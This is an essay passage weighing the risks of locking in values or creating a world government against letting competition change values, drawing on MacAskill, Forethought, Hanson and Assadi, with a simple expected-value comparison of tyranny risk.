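People who can make values permanent may choose bad ones. If Condorcet had been able to lock in his idea of progress, it would have included the disappearance of "savage nations". MacAskill points out that anyone with convictions has a motive to lock them in, since a liberal fears that fascists may one day take over and a fascist fears that liberals may. Each may think it reckless to leave society's values open to change.

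A body strong enough to end competition everywhere could also become a tyranny, and there would be no rival to defeat it or neighbouring state to flee to. Forethought thinks people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for fun.

How much risk of tyranny is worth taking depends on how bad tyranny would be. Suppose unrestrained competition leads to a future worth 0.2 of the best feasible one, and a world government that doesn't become a tyranny leads to one worth 0.5. If a tyranny is worth 0, a world government has the higher expected value as long as the chance of tyranny is below 60%. If a tyranny is worth −1, as bad as the best future is good, the chance has to be below 20%.

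### Hanson's case for letting values change

Hanson thinks people should worry less about what their descendants will value. In a reply on Overcoming Bias to Scott Alexander's essay about competitive traps, he notes that evolution gave us our values by changing those of our ancestors, and he expects it to keep doing so. Some preferences, such as wanting respect, will probably survive almost anything, while others depend more on circumstances. If our descendants communicated mostly by text, they might lose interest in music and care more about written art. Hanson doesn't find this terrible and can't see why anyone should risk everything to prevent it.

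Hanson also thinks a single global system would be dangerous even if its rulers meant well. Large institutions tend to rot or destroy themselves, and so far only competition from outside has reliably replaced them. Global rulers might forbid people to settle distant stars because they could not control the settlers there. He prefers to try solutions on a small scale and let others copy the ones that work.

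Hanson's music example is persuasive partly because so little is at stake. It would be much worse if our descendants stopped caring about suffering, or stopped having experiences. Hanson replies that we have no good reason to think competition is more likely than a single ruling AI to end experience. This is a fair reply to someone who wants such an AI, but a weaker one to someone who wants a treaty that expires in twenty years.

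He also argues that competition has ruled animal life for half a billion years and that, on average, the lives of creatures with brains seem to have been worth living. Nobody has shown that these lives were worth living on average, and the enormous number of animals that die soon after birth gives reason to doubt it. Small trials are good for testing hospital records or tax laws, where a failure stays local, but they wouldn't help if the first group to try something could claim most of space before anyone else had judged the result.

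People who fear competition much more than Hanson does may still be unable to do much about it. Assadi warns that reducing the risk of value erosion may be intractable or may create serious dangers of its own. He says that choosing the future would require knowing a great deal about the distant consequences of present actions, and he leaves open whether anyone could ever know enough. Even a solution on one planet might not last, because the same problem would return whenever two civilisations met. Someone could be right that competition is leading somewhere terrible and still choose a remedy that makes things worse, which is a reason to prefer remedies that people can later undo.
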